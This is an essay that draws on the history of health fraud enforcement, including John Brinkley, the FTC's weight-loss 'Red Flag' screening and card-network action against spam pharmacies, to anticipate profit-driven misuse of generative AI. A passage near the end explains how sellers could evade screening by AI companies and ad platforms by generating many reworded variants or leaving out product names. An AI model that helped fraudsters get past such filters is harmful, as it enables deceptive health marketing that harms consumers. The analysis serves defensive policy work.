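# What health fraud enforcement history predicts about low-sophistication AI misuse

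## Health fraud as a business and the ways it has been controlled

Health fraud is the sale of a product or service with false or unproven claims that it treats, prevents or cures a condition. Sellers have used newspapers, the post, radio, television, email and social media. Their promises, such as weight loss, restored virility, or a cure for diabetes or pain, have changed less than the media. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food and medicines, uses a similar definition in *CPG Sec 120.500 Health Fraud* (1995), a guide for its enforcement staff. The FDA's definition also covers people who sell a worthless remedy in good faith. This matters because many of the people who write the adverts never see the product.

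Most of these sellers are low-sophistication actors, meaning people who misuse ordinary, widely available tools for gain and have no special technical skill. The term covers a mail-order pill seller in 1925 as well as a seller with a Facebook advertising account today. Because their tools are ordinary, these sellers depend on the businesses that supply them. Such a business, whether a bank, an advertising platform or, lately, an AI company, is a gatekeeper. A control is any measure that a gatekeeper, regulator, court or police force uses to stop or limit a fraudulent seller.

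People who misuse generative AI for money have a good deal in common with health fraudsters. They want profit, so a measure that raises their costs can drive them out of business even if nobody identifies them. They use the same tools as millions of honest customers, so suppliers have to tell bad uses from good ones. They also tend to come back under another name or through another supplier after someone stops them. The comparison covers only misuse for profit, though. Someone who uses a chatbot to harass a former partner sells nothing and doesn't need a bank or courier to do harm.

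### What the law requires

In the United States, a product's legal status depends largely on what its seller claims it does. A cinnamon capsule is a food supplement, which a company can sell without FDA approval. If the seller advertises it as a cure for diabetes, the FDA will generally treat it as a drug, and a company needs FDA approval before it can market a new drug. The seller of a supplement may claim on the label that it supports the normal working of the body (a "structure/function" claim). The seller must notify the FDA of the wording but doesn't have to wait for its consent.

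The European Union has similar rules. Its food law forbids sellers to claim that any food, including a supplement, can prevent, treat or cure a human disease. Its 2002 directive on food supplements allows member states to ask for notification but does not require approval before sale, although novel ingredients need authorisation.

In the US, the FDA leads enforcement on labels and packaging, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, leads on advertising. Under the FTC's guidance for sellers of health products, an advertiser must have competent and reliable scientific evidence for a health claim before the advert runs, and is responsible for what a reasonable reader would infer as well as what the advert literally says. One example in the guidance is an advert for an ointment called "Arthricure" that "maintains joint health", with photographs of a woman first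 using a walking frame and then dancing. The FTC treats this as a claim about arthritis, even if the text doesn't say so. Liability can extend to advertising agencies, distributors, retailers and paid experts as well as the product's owner.

None of this keeps a false cure off the market, because both agencies act after sales begin. Under its guide, the FDA gives top priority to products likely to cause injury. A harmless pill that leads a patient to put off real treatment ranks lower. The promoter of a new product with uncertain sales usually gets a warning letter, with stronger action to follow if a national or large regional market develops. Between 1998 and the guidance's publication in 2022, the FTC counted more than 200 cases over health products, or eight or nine a year.

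### John R. Brinkley and the problem of displacement

The career of John R. Brinkley, the "goat gland doctor", shows well what a seller does once the authorities act. Brinkley never finished medical school and practised with diplomas that the Kansas Historical Society's *John R. Brinkley* calls fraudulent or questionable. He settled in Milford, Kansas, in 1916 and began implanting goat testicles in men as a remedy for impotence, and eventually for high blood pressure and epilepsy too. He charged $750. Witnesses before the state medical board said such a minor operation would have been worth no more than $100 even if it had worked.

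Brinkley's radio station, KFKB, brought in both patients and a second income. In three half-hour programs a day, he read out listeners' letters, diagnosed the writers and prescribed his own remedies by number, and druggists who stocked the remedies paid a fee on the sales. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reported in *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission* (1931) that on 1 April 1930 he prescribed for 44 people and recommended his own preparations to 34 of them. It also reported that the druggists' fees made up $27,856 of the station's $37,901 in income from February to April that year.

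The Federal Radio Commission, which then licensed broadcasters, refused on 13 June 1930 to renew KFKB's licence. Brinkley won a court stay and remained on the air until he lost his appeal in 1931, though short accounts of his life give 1930 as the year he lost both licences. The Kansas medical board revoked his right to practise on 17 September 1930, and another federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, upheld that decision in *Brinkley v. Hassig* (1936). He also ran for governor of Kansas in 1930 as a write-in candidate and took nearly 30 per cent of the vote. According to Plains Humanities, a University of Nebraska site, he hoped to appoint a new medical board.

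When that failed, Brinkley moved. In 1931 his new station, XER, began regular broadcasts from Villa Acuña, Mexico, across the river from Del Rio, Texas. By 1933 he had moved his hospital to Del Rio and replaced goat glands with prostate treatments. He also prescribed by post, at $2 a letter. KFKB, the regional station he lost through the Commission's refusal, had run on 5,000 watts. XER's successor, which much of North America could hear, ran on 500,000 by 1938, according to SNAC, an online directory of archival collections.

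Congress tried to close the gap in 1934. The commission's chairman, Eugene Sykes, asked for a law against American studios that fed programmes by wire to foreign transmitters, and named Brinkley as a target. The House committee that handled the bill printed his letter in *Regulation of American Broadcasting Companies Operating Across the International Border* (1934). Sykes expected the law to make life "very much harder" for the border stations' owners, who would have to go abroad to speak, but he did not expect it to silence the stations. The committee also removed an exemption for programmes that an American station carried at the same time, because Sykes feared that offenders would buy time on a small station nearby to qualify.

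Sykes believed that the bill covered recordings, but in December 1937 a third appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned the convictions of Norman Baker, another border broadcaster, and an associate. The two men had recorded their talks on discs in Laredo, Texas, and sent the discs over the border for broadcast. The statute required a permit to produce a "mechanical or physical reproduction of sound waves" in the United States for a foreign station. In *Baker v. United States* (1937) the judges reasoned that a disc reproduces sound only when someone plays it, and Baker's discs were played in Mexico. Brinkley also worked with recorded programmes at Del Rio, but the ruling did not concern him.

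Mexico acted next, sending troops to shut down XER in 1934 after Brinkley had ignored fines and warnings, exceeded his allotted hours, broadcast only in English and advertised his remedies without a Mexican licence, as *Time* reported in *XER Silenced*. He was back on the air the following year under the call sign XERA.

Brinkley's downfall began when he sued Morris Fishbein, editor of the American Medical Association's magazine *Hygeia*, for libel for calling him a charlatan in print. He lost, and on 1 March 1940 the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Brinkley v. Fishbein* (1940), relying largely on his admissions in the witness box, including a gross income of about $100,000 a month. He also faced malpractice suits and a federal indictment for mail fraud. He filed for bankruptcy on 17 January 1941, according to *Radio quack made millions off his listeners* in the *Hays Free Press*. Mexico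 closed XERA late that year, and he died on 26 May 1942.

Displacement is a seller's move to another supplier, channel, product or country after a control is in place, and Brinkley made nearly all of these moves. He went from Kansas to Texas and Mexico, from goat-gland to prostate treatments, and from selling through druggists to selling by post. More than ten years passed between the first refusal and the bankruptcy. Each time he lost a licence he looked for another, but he could not escape the pressures that fell on him personally, above all the lawsuits, by moving.

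### The steps of a sale and who controls them

Brinkley controlled his own station, hospital and druggists' association. His successors rent almost everything, so they depend on more outside businesses. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traced one online drug sale from end to end. In October 2010 a network of hijacked computers sent out an email advert for Viagra. The link led to a web address registered nine days earlier with a Russian company. A computer in China directed the visitor to the site, which was hosted on a machine in Brazil. The checkout page ran from Turkey. The buyer's card payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later the tablets arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

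A false-cure advert on a social network today goes through the same stages. The advertising platform decides whether to run it. Buyers who click on it reach a landing page with the sales pitch, for which the seller needs a domain name from a registrar and space from a hosting company. Some sellers hide the pitch from inspectors. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a study of paid articles on news sites, found domains whose front page belonged to an architectural firm or a manufacturer, while specific pages deeper in the site carried the deceptive article. Health products were the most common sensitive subject in the articles.

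To accept card payments, the seller needs a merchant account. An acquiring bank provides the account and is liable for the payments that pass through it. A payment processor often handles the technical side, and Visa or Mastercard sets the rules. Delivery comes last, and most fraudulent sellers do send something. A buyer who receives nothing can dispute the payment and have it reversed (a chargeback), and repeated chargebacks put the merchant account at risk.

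Levchenko and colleagues compared the stages by what a seller would pay to recover from a loss at each. The table lists these 2011 prices by stage.

| Step | What the seller needs | Gatekeepers | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert | An audience | Advertising platform, news site, email provider | Not priced |
| Landing page | Domain name and hosting | Registrar, hosting company | Under $1 for a domain in bulk; from about $30 a month for a host that ignores complaints |
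| Checkout and payment | Merchant account | Payment processor, acquiring bank, card network | Five days or more through an intermediary, days or weeks direct with a bank, plus fees |
| Delivery | Stock and postage | Supplier, courier, customs | Probably low, since suppliers seemed plentiful |

The team singled out banking as the weak point because a new domain costs a dollar, while replacing a bank means a week without card payments. There are thousands of banks, but few will knowingly accept customers the industry calls high-risk. The intermediaries that do accept them hold back part of the sales revenue as security.

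### Affiliate marketing

The person who places an advert usually does not own the product. In affiliate marketing, independent advertisers bring in buyers and earn a commission on each sale. Honest retailers use this arrangement too, but deceptive sellers rely on it heavily. *Conspiracy Brokers* (2022), a study of how conspiracy videos on YouTube make money, found affiliate links on almost 95 per cent of the deceptive advertising pages it came across. One of those pages sold an untested supplement as a cure for type 2 diabetes. People in the trade call the health branch of affiliate marketing "nutra", according to Atanasova's *Clickbait Cures*, an investigation of false-cure adverts on Facebook and Google.

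The fullest measurement is in *Partnërka in Crime* (Le Pochat, Ballard and colleagues, 2025). A merchant posts an "offer" with an affiliate network, a company that acts as broker. The offer states the commission, the countries where affiliates may advertise and what the customer must do before the affiliate earns anything. An affiliate who joins the network receives a link containing a personal code, then spends their own money on adverts that lead to that link. When a customer buys, the merchant reports the code to the network, and the network pays the affiliate.

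Affiliates look for offers on public search sites called aggregators. The researchers regularly copied 23 of these sites from March 2020 to September 2024. After they removed the reputable brands they could identify, 449,891 offers from 1,165 networks remained. About one in nine (51,305) concerned health or beauty. The median commission across all offers was $2.60, but more than half of the health and beauty offers paid above $10, and offers for "keto" diet products paid a median of $80. An affiliate who earns $80 a sale can spend up to that much on advertising to win each customer. The merchant must expect to collect more than $80 from that customer, commonly through unwanted repeat deliveries. The data cover what merchants offered, not what people bought, so they don't show how many people were harmed.

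This division of labour makes the business easy to enter. Some networks ask new affiliates for little more than a username and a password, though others interview them. Guides advise beginners to start with cheap offers in loosely regulated countries, and Le Pochat and colleagues suggest that they then move on to better-paid scams, including supplements. Dividing the work also spreads the blame. The merchant can plead ignorance of the adverts, the affiliate can plead ignorance of the product, and the network can claim that it only introduced them.

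Because 47 networks carried half of all the offers, anyone who wants to intervene could focus on a small number of targets, though turnover may make this harder. During the study, 639 networks appeared on the aggregators and 544 disappeared, although some of those may only have started or stopped advertising there. Adscend Media, which faced a lawsuit over spam in 2012, and CPALead, which researchers linked to survey scams in 2013, were both still among the 20 largest networks.

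### What generative AI changes

Generative AI makes almost everything the buyer sees before paying cheaper to produce. According to Le Pochat and colleagues, health offers usually rely on testimonials, probably invented, from doctors, celebrities and ordinary customers. *Paid to Look Like Truth* also describes fake authors, fake comments and recycled photographs. A seller once had to write, steal or commission all of these. Now a chatbot can draft the testimonial, an image model can supply the customer's face, and a voice model can produce a deepfake, a fabricated recording or video in which a real doctor appears to recommend a pill. Brinkley had to spend an hour and a half a day at a microphone to answer a few dozen letters, all of which a language model could answer privately at any hour.

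Translation may matter as much as any of this. Affiliate guides rank countries by wealth and regulation, and list local languages among the obstacles to reaching the poorest markets. Machine translation removes most of the language barrier, but commissions in those markets would still be low, so sellers are more likely to gain in wealthy countries whose languages have few speakers.

AI leaves the other parts of the sale much as they were. A seller still has to take payment, buy an audience and ship a parcel, and a model cannot open a merchant account on its own credit. This is true even of Medvi, a drug seller that ran its marketing on AI tools. Buying an audience may become more expensive if cheap adverts bring in more sellers who bid for the same space. But AI also helps sellers indirectly. When a platform removes adverts by matching them against earlier copies, it has little to match if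 every version is new, so a seller loses less than before when an advert is taken down.

AI companies are also gatekeepers, since they can close a user's account. Losing an account hurts the user less if they can quickly get the same text or images from a competitor or from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission.

### When a control binds

Replacement cost is the money and time a seller needs to restore something that a control has taken away. Levchenko and colleagues counted the price of the new resource separately from the revenue lost in the meantime. Adding the two gives *c*, the cost of one replacement. A control binds when *f* × *c* > *m*, where *f* is the number of times a month someone imposes it and *m* is the monthly margin the seller would earn undisturbed.

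In a hypothetical example, a seller clears $20,000 in a 30-day month. If a registrar canceled the seller's domain every day and each replacement cost $1, the seller would lose only $30 a month. Losing a merchant account would do far more damage. If a bank closed the account and a new one cost $2,000 in fees and took five days to open, each closure would cost about $5,330, including about $3,330 in lost earnings. The seller could absorb one closure a year, but four a month would cost more than $21,000, which exceeds its monthly earnings and would put it out of business.

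A seller who opens spare merchant accounts in advance loses no trading days. That lowers *c* to the $2,000 in fees, and the bank would then have to strike more than ten times a month to have the same effect. The replacement cost that matters is therefore the one after sellers have adapted, and figures from the first weeks of a crackdown will tend to overstate its effect.

Legal action is severe but rare, the opposite of cancelling a domain. A large judgment or a prison sentence can ruin a seller, but eight or nine FTC cases a year is a small number beside 51,305 health and beauty offers in four and a half years, even though one case can cover many products. Fear of legal action may still deter sellers who expect to be among the few who face it, although it did not seem to deter Brinkley. The test understates the effect of legal action to the extent that people fear it.

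The test also applies to one seller at a time. If a control ruins one affiliate but leaves the offer on the aggregator, another affiliate can pick it up the same day. To shrink the trade, the control also has to constrain newcomers, who usually have thinner margins but have not yet lost anything.

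## Weight-loss adverts in newspapers and on television, 2001–2005

Before social networks sold advertising, sellers of miracle pills often needed a newspaper, magazine or broadcaster to run their adverts, and any of these could refuse. In 2003 the FTC listed seven weight-loss claims that cannot be true and urged publishers and broadcasters to reject any advert that made one. FTC staff counted false claims in 2001 and again in 2004, which gives a weak before-and-after measurement of this screening.

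### What the FTC found in 2001

The FTC brought its first weight-loss case in 1927, against a cream that supposedly dissolved fat, and brought 81 in the 1990s, more than in all the earlier decades combined. *Weight-Loss Advertising* (Cleland, Gross and colleagues, 2002), a report by FTC staff, covers 300 adverts from television, radio, print, direct mail, email and websites, most of them from February to May 2001. Nearly 40 per cent made at least one claim that was almost certainly false. Another 15 per cent made a claim that was very likely false or at least lacked adequate evidence.

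In one advert, a woman said she had gone from 268 pounds to 148 in seven weeks without changing how she ate. That would take a deficit of 8,571 calories a day, which even a total fast would not produce. *Cosmopolitan*, *McCall's*, the *National Enquirer* and six other publications ran the advert.

The lawsuits had not kept particular remedies off the market either, since an order against one seller did not bind others. Of 81 adverts for supplements, creams and patches that named their ingredients, 35 relied on substances that the FTC had challenged in earlier cases.

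Cleland and colleagues saw little effect from two earlier appeals to the media. In 1997 the FTC wrote to more than 100 publications that had run adverts it was challenging, and in 2000 a coalition it worked with started a campaign called "Ad Nauseam". The big television networks ABC, CBS and NBC already demanded evidence for every claim, but most other outlets made little or no attempt to check.

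### Seven claims that cannot be true

In November 2002 the FTC put eight common claims to ten specialists in nutrition and obesity and asked whether any nonprescription pill, supplement, cream, patch, wrap or device could live up to them. All ten rejected six of the claims, and one specialist was unsure about the other two, according to the FTC's *Deception in Weight-Loss Advertising Workshop* (2003). Staff dropped one of the eight, a promise to remove fat only from chosen parts of the body, because few adverts made it. The other seven became the "Red Flag" list, which the FTC published in December 2003. It covers promises that a product:

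- takes off two pounds or more a week, for a month or longer, without diet or exercise;
- takes off a lot of weight however much the user eats;
- keeps the weight off for good, even after the user stops taking it;
- takes off a lot of weight by blocking the absorption of fat or calories;
- safely takes off more than three pounds a week for over four weeks;
- takes off a lot of weight for everyone;
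- takes off a lot of weight when the user wears it or rubs it into the skin.

With the list, an advertising clerk can check an advert by reading it, without finding and judging the trials, because specialists had already done the scientific work for every newspaper and station in the country. A few studies had reported some weight loss without dieting, so staff set the threshold for the first claim at two pounds a week, well above those results. That left an advertiser little room to produce a trial in its defence.

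Most publishers lacked the money or time to check adverts fully. The Magazine Publishers of America and Newspaper Association of America pointed out in their joint *Comments of the Magazine Publishers of America* of February 2003 that *Good Housekeeping* spent $2.4 million a year on checking, more than the gross revenue of 90 per cent of American magazines. Newspapers sometimes received pre-printed adverts only hours before they went to press. FTC staff thought using the list would take minimal resources, since most outlets already glanced at each advert for taste and legality.

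The two associations still opposed the list. They argued that sales staff could not judge science, so nervous publishers would refuse all weight-loss adverts, including honest ones. They also argued that a publisher that volunteered to screen adverts might take on a legal duty to do it well, and readers could then sue over any false advert it missed. Their best argument was that if the list ruled out a promise of substantial weight loss "for all users", an advertiser could delete "all" and convey much the same message. The FTC had made a similar point in the 1930s, when it advised Congress against defining deception in the statute because people would always think of a method that the definition missed.

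FTC staff replied that the scheme was voluntary and did not have to be perfect. They expected advertisers to drop the false claims to keep access to readers and viewers. Both sides expected advertisers to rewrite their copy, but they disagreed about how much deception would remain.

### The 2004 survey

FTC staff reported the results in the *2004 Weight-Loss Advertising Survey* (2005). From February to May 2004, a contractor monitored six television networks, more than 40 national cable networks, more than 90 local television markets, 26 radio markets and about 635 print titles. It gathered 1,156 weight-loss adverts and discarded 863 that were duplicates or promoted things the list does not cover, such as diet shakes and prescription drugs. That left 293 distinct adverts, of which 127 came from magazines, 61 from radio, 44 from newspapers and their inserts, 31 from television and 30 from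 supermarket tabloids.

Two coders separately read each advert and answered specific questions about it, and staff later combined the answers to determine whether the advert made a listed claim. For the claim about safely losing more than three pounds a week, for example, the coders noted whether the advert promised that rate for more than four weeks, whether it called the product safe and what it said about medical supervision. They took any disagreement they could not settle to a supervisor. FTC staff then reviewed every advert that the coding had identified as making a listed claim.

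For the comparison, staff used the 98 of the 300 adverts from 2001 that promoted the same kinds of product in the same kinds of media.

| Adverts making a listed claim | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven | 48 of 98 (49%) | 45 of 293 (15%) |
| Two pounds or more a week without diet or exercise | 42 of 98 (43%) | 16 of 293 (5%) |
| Any of the seven, in a fixed group of women's magazines | 6 of 13 (46%) | 5 of 34 (15%) |

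The FTC cautioned that neither sample behind these figures was representative of weight-loss advertising as a whole, and that an advert with none of the seven claims could still deceive. Its staff also could not show that their initiative had caused the fall.

Differences in method are another reason to compare the two years with caution. In 2001 staff accepted newspaper adverts only if they mentioned a specific amount of weight loss, which is part of the first listed claim. They also picked some magazines because of their record of running dubious adverts. The 2004 contractor did not filter newspaper adverts in this way, so the 2001 figure is probably too high by comparison. The 2004 figure may be too low, because the staff review could remove adverts from the count but could not add any. Staff cleared 19 adverts that the coders had flagged. Without those changes, the rate would have been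 22 per cent. That is still less than half of the 2001 figure of 49 per cent, so these problems probably don't explain the whole fall.

The magazines offer the closest comparison, because staff looked at nearly the same titles in the same months. The number of adverts with a listed claim barely changed, from six to five, while the number without one rose from seven to 29. The share with a listed claim therefore fell mostly because there were more adverts without one, and the counts can't show whether the sellers who placed them were honest or merely careful to avoid the listed claims.

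### The lawsuits alongside

The FTC kept suing sellers while it asked for help, filing cases against Mark Nutritionals and Slim Down Solution in December 2002 and January 2003. This kind of pressure may account for some of the fall. Publishers also had reason to worry, because FTC officials had hinted in public before the list came out that they might act against outlets that ran false adverts, although the publishers' associations doubted that the law allowed it.

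In November 2004 the FTC announced "Operation Big Fat Lie", lawsuits against six companies, accusing each of making at least one listed claim. It had sued seven others since April. One of the six sold tablets of "Nepalese Mineral Pitch" that supposedly took off 37 pounds in eight weeks. The FTC filed its complaint against that company on 27 October, and the next day the court froze the company's assets and halted sales.

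These six cases came too late to explain the survey's result, but they show that screening was patchy. The adverts had run in outlets including *Cosmopolitan*, the *Dallas Morning News* and the *San Francisco Chronicle*. The FTC sent the outlets a reminder, with a copy of the advert and a note of each listed claim in it.

### How sellers could respond

A seller whose advert is refused only has to write another, so by the replacement-cost test, a list of forbidden claims will almost never shut a business down. The list could still cut the seller's margin if the milder advert brings in fewer buyers, but how often that happens is uncertain. Cawley, Avery and Eisenberg (2013), in *The Effect of Deceptive Advertising on Consumption of the Advertised Good*, found that exposure to deceptive weight-loss adverts was associated with a higher probability of buying among men and a lower one among women.

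The 2004 survey did not look for rewording, but some of its figures are consistent with it. The steepest fall was in the claim that included a number, and a seller can avoid making that claim by leaving the number out. In 2004, 44 per cent of adverts described the product as tested or proven, compared with 21 per cent in the same media in 2001, although the two samples covered somewhat different products. Testimonials became less common, on a similarly rough comparison, but 55 of the 137 adverts that used them in 2004 featured people who said they had lost at least 40 pounds. A testimonial that says "I lost 40 pounds" without giving a time period or mentioning diet breaks none of the seven rules.

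Ten years later, the FTC warned that some advertisers took care to avoid the exact wording of the listed claims or added qualifiers such as "helps" and "up to". It gave no figures for how many did so.

Outlets also ran adverts that the list should have stopped. The trade publication The Tan Sheet, in *FTC "Disappointed" By Abundance Of Red Flag Weight-Loss Ads*, reported that Richard Cleland, the FTC official who had led the 2001 study, was unhappy with a run of such adverts in print. Sensa, a powder that customers sprinkled on their food, was advertised for six years on television and radio and in magazines and newspapers. The lawyers Felsten, Driscoll and colleagues (2014), in *Operation Failed Resolution*, took the case as evidence that misleading claims are hard to catch when they don't look extreme, such as a promise to lose two pounds a week without diet or exercise. Yet that promise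 is the first claim on the list when the advert makes it for a month.

Sellers could also move to media where nobody screened adverts. Direct mail, email and websites supplied more than a third of the 2001 adverts, and the 2004 survey excluded all three because no third party stood between seller and reader. In the FTC's surveys of consumer fraud, the share of victims whom sellers reached through the internet rose from one in five in the 2005 survey to one in three in 2011, according to Consumerist's *Bogus Weight-Loss Products, Fraudulent Prizes Top List Of Biggest Scams* (2013). This rise is consistent with displacement but doesn't prove it, because the figures cover every kind of fraud and honest shopping was also moving online. Weight-loss products remained the most common fraud, with 5.1 million victims in the FTC's 2011 survey and about 6.5 million in 2017, according to the Food and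 Drug Law Institute's history *The Hundred Years War* (2026). Free-trial sellers did well online in those years without needing newspapers.

### Gut Check

In January 2014 the FTC replaced the Red Flag guide with "Gut Check" and wrote to publishers and broadcasters again. It released the new guide together with settlements in four cases totaling almost $34 million, including $26.5 million from Sensa's makers.

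The seven claims stayed the same. For each one, the guide gives examples of how an advertiser might paraphrase it, some for invented products such as "FatFoe". A promise to drop four dress sizes in a month without changing one's eating habits counts as a version of the first claim, even though it doesn't mention pounds. Under the guide, an advert in which a customer reports losing more than 15 pounds should also normally disclose how much a typical user can expect to lose.

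Catching paraphrases closes some of the gaps, but it makes the check harder to apply because staff have to recognise a meaning as well as a phrase. Readers are likely to disagree about whether an advert promises permanent results or results for everyone. In the 2004 coding, this was the issue in 17 of the 19 adverts that trained coders flagged and FTC staff then cleared. Staff repeatedly considered whether "speeds up your metabolism" implies that a product works for every user, and decided that it does not.

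### Screening by software

FTC staff measured what happened when people read adverts, so applying their results to software is a prediction by analogy. The results for numerical claims should carry over well, because a program can find "30 pounds in 30 days", calculate that this is seven pounds a week and reject the advert, and it can do this millions of times a day.

Vague claims will be harder to screen. A language model can judge paraphrases for far less than *Good Housekeeping* paid its staff, but it has no agreed answers to learn from on the claims that divided the FTC's own readers. A seller with a chatbot can also produce a hundred versions of a refused advert and submit them until one passes, learning from each refusal roughly where the line is. The publishers' warning about deleting "all" has more force when rewriting takes so little effort. Checks on who is advertising, rather than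 on what the advert claims, avoid this particular problem.

An AI company that screens prompts may also never learn what the product is. The seven claims are impossible only for nonprescription products, and some could be true of surgery or a prescription drug. Even with the finished adverts in front of them, FTC staff dropped six from the 2004 sample because they could not tell whether the claims were about the product on sale. Someone who asks a chatbot for a testimonial from a woman who lost 40 pounds might run a diet clinic, be writing a novel or be selling a worthless pill. The company can refuse a request that names a supplement and promises two pounds a week without dieting, but the seller can leave out the name and add it afterwards. The advertising platform sees the claim and the product together, so the same rules should catch more there than at the chatbot.

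## Online pharmacies and the card networks, 2010–2012

When a newspaper refused a diet-pill advert, the seller lost little, because the seller could rewrite the copy or send it elsewhere. Sellers lose far more when they can no longer take card payments. From 2010 to 2012, a group of American computer scientists measured how much by ordering from illegal online pharmacies and tracing the payments to the banks that received them.

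These pharmacies sold prescription drugs, mainly Viagra and similar pills, without a valid prescription. Not every sale was health fraud, since many customers wanted the real drug and bought again. But customers could not be sure what they would receive. In one set of test purchases cited in the *Rogue Rx Activity Report* (2022) from NABP, the association of American pharmacy regulators, 37 per cent of the samples contained no active ingredient. Some of the same businesses also sold herbal pills with names like ManXtenz.

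### How a card payment works

A card payment involves five parties, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless*. The cardholder has a card from an issuing bank, and the merchant has an account with an acquiring bank. The card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, connects the two banks.

When a customer types a card number into a checkout page, the merchant sends the number and the price to the acquiring bank, which asks the issuing bank over the card network to authorise the payment. The issuing bank can see which bank is asking, that bank's country, how much money the customer has, and a four-digit merchant category code for the type of business (5912 for pharmacies). If it approves the payment, it reserves the money. The acquiring bank collects the money later, often within a day or so, in a step called settlement.

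The acquiring bank remains liable for months after settlement, because cardholders can still dispute a payment and the merchant may have disappeared by then. Banks therefore class some trades as high-risk, including online pharmacies, pornography and multi-level marketing, and those that serve them charge higher fees. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2 per cent of its sales in fees, while an intermediary that serves high-risk merchants may take 10 per cent or more, plus up to $2 a transaction.

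High-risk merchants also have to accept a holdback, a share of their revenue that the bank or intermediary keeps in case of disputes. It is usually 10 per cent, held for 90 to 180 days. If someone shows that the merchant was selling illegally, the bank can use the holdback to pay fines, and the merchant may never get the money back.

### Three banks

Levchenko and colleagues, who had followed the Viagra order from a spam email to the bank in Azerbaijan, wanted to know how many banks the trade depended on. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010. Their software visited sites that accounted for 98 per cent of the links, grouped pages with similar text and picked out those that sold drugs and herbal pills, replica luxury goods or pirated software. Almost all of these shops belonged to 45 affiliate programmes, each doing the work of both the merchant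 and the affiliate network.

The team then tried to make 120 purchases from the main programmes, and 76 led to an authorised payment. The company that issued the team's prepaid Visa cards identified the acquiring bank for each of these payments, and only 13 banks were involved. Three of them handled payment for over 95 per cent of the goods that spam advertised: Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, the St Kitts and Nevis Anguilla National Bank, and the Latvian branch of DnB Nord.

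That percentage is a share of spam, not of sales, because the team weighted each programme by the volume of email promoting it. It also depends on the assumption that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which the test purchases supported with two exceptions.

The sellers could change banks but had few to choose from. In early 2011 DnB Nord closed nearly all of these accounts, and the biggest pharmacy programmes moved together from Azerigazbank to Bank Standard, also in Azerbaijan. Bank Standard was the only new bank the team found in four months of further purchases. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain types of payment to a list of banks that served these sellers, as they already did with some online gambling. Test buyers could update the list faster than sellers could open accounts. The team expected political resistance, and brand owners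 soon tried a different method.

### The leaked ledgers

Test purchases identified the banks but not how much money passed through them. That information became available after the owners of rival Russian programmes fell out and somebody copied both sides' records and passed them to journalists, police and researchers. McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues analysed the records in *PharmaLeaks*. The records included every test order the team had placed with the three programmes, with the correct details, which is good evidence that the records were genuine.

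| Programme | Period | Customers | Orders billed | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlavMed | January 2007 to April 2010 | 584,199 | 699,516 | $81 million |
| SpamIt | June 2007 to April 2010 | 535,365 | 704,169 | $92 million |
| RX-Promotion | October 2009 to December 2010 | 59,769 to 69,446 | 71,294 | $12 million |

Affiliate commissions were the largest cost, typically 30 to 40 per cent of each sale. In 2009 GlavMed and SpamIt together spent 37 per cent of their revenue on commissions, about 12 per cent on shipping, 10 per cent on card processing and 6 per cent on the drugs themselves. After overheads, a successful programme kept 10 to 20 per cent of revenue. The top 10 per cent of affiliates brought in 75 to 90 per cent of the revenue, and the median GlavMed affiliate earned $292 a year.

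Nearly all of GlavMed and SpamIt's revenue came from card payments. Visa accounted for 67 per cent, Mastercard for 23 per cent and American Express for 6 per cent. The two programmes tried 21 payment providers, but three processed 84 per cent of the revenue.

The ledgers also show how RX-Promotion fared after losing part of its card processing. The programme sold controlled drugs such as oxycodone, and its payment provider ran those sales through a bank in Iceland. On 10 May 2010 the bank closed the accounts after a complaint from Visa. New accounts in Azerbaijan were not ready until 2 August, twelve weeks later. Meanwhile, sales to both new and returning customers fell, the programme paid large fines, and it lost money in at least one month. But it survived, and in September it kept more than 30 per cent of its revenue, its best of the seven months for which the researchers had full accounts.

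### Complaints from brand owners

In June 2011 Visa classed pharmacies as high-risk and required banks that took on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital. It also named the unlawful sale of prescription drugs as an example of a forbidden transaction and raised its fines. In September the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a trade body for brand owners, announced a portal where its members could report sites.

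The card networks' complaint process doesn't require a judge or police officer at any stage. The brand owner buys a fake from the site and sends the payment details to the card network, which identifies the acquiring bank and warns it of possible fines. The bank can then contest the complaint, stop the sales, or pay fines that rise with each violation. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2012), a news site that covers online crime, the manager of one pharmacy programme told a Russian forum that fines of $25,000 for each domain that sold branded drugs had begun in November 2011.

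This gave McCoy and colleagues a natural experiment for *Priceless*. They obtained details of roughly 170 complaints from November 2011 onward against the merchant accounts of more than 25 affiliate programmes. They could compare these with their own test purchases from 40 programmes (25 selling drugs and 15 selling pirated software). Over two years they attempted 676 purchases and completed 429 (299 from pharmacies and 130 from software sellers).

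The data cover only Visa purchases, with very few between April and August 2011. Some of the 247 failures probably happened because the seller recognised a test buyer, not because it had lost its bank.

PharmCash, a medium-sized pharmacy programme, had one account at the State Bank of Mauritius and one at TBC Bank in Georgia. A brand owner complained about both in mid-November 2011, and within two months neither was in use. PharmCash opened a new account at each bank, lost those after another round of complaints, and moved to the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China. Two months was unusually slow, since in all but a handful of cases an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

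### What happened next

Accounts also close without a complaint, so the researchers compared those accounts with the ones that closed after a complaint. For each account that had gone out of use, they looked at how their next purchase from the same programme went. A "known" account in the table is one they had already seen the programme use.

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) | All, no complaint (185) | All, complaint (48) |
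|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank, known account | 12% (17) | 6% (2) | 7% (3) | 6% (1) | 11% (20) | 6% (3) |
| Same bank, new account | 23% (32) | 3% (1) | 34% (15) | 6% (1) | 25% (47) | 4% (2) |
| Another bank, known account | 11% (15) | 28% (9) | 11% (5) | 25% (4) | 11% (20) | 27% (13) |
| Another bank, new account | 36% (51) | 50% (16) | 30% (13) | 25% (4) | 35% (64) | 42% (20) |
| No further successful purchase | 18% (26) | 13% (4) | 18% (8) | 38% (6) | 18% (34) | 21% (10) |

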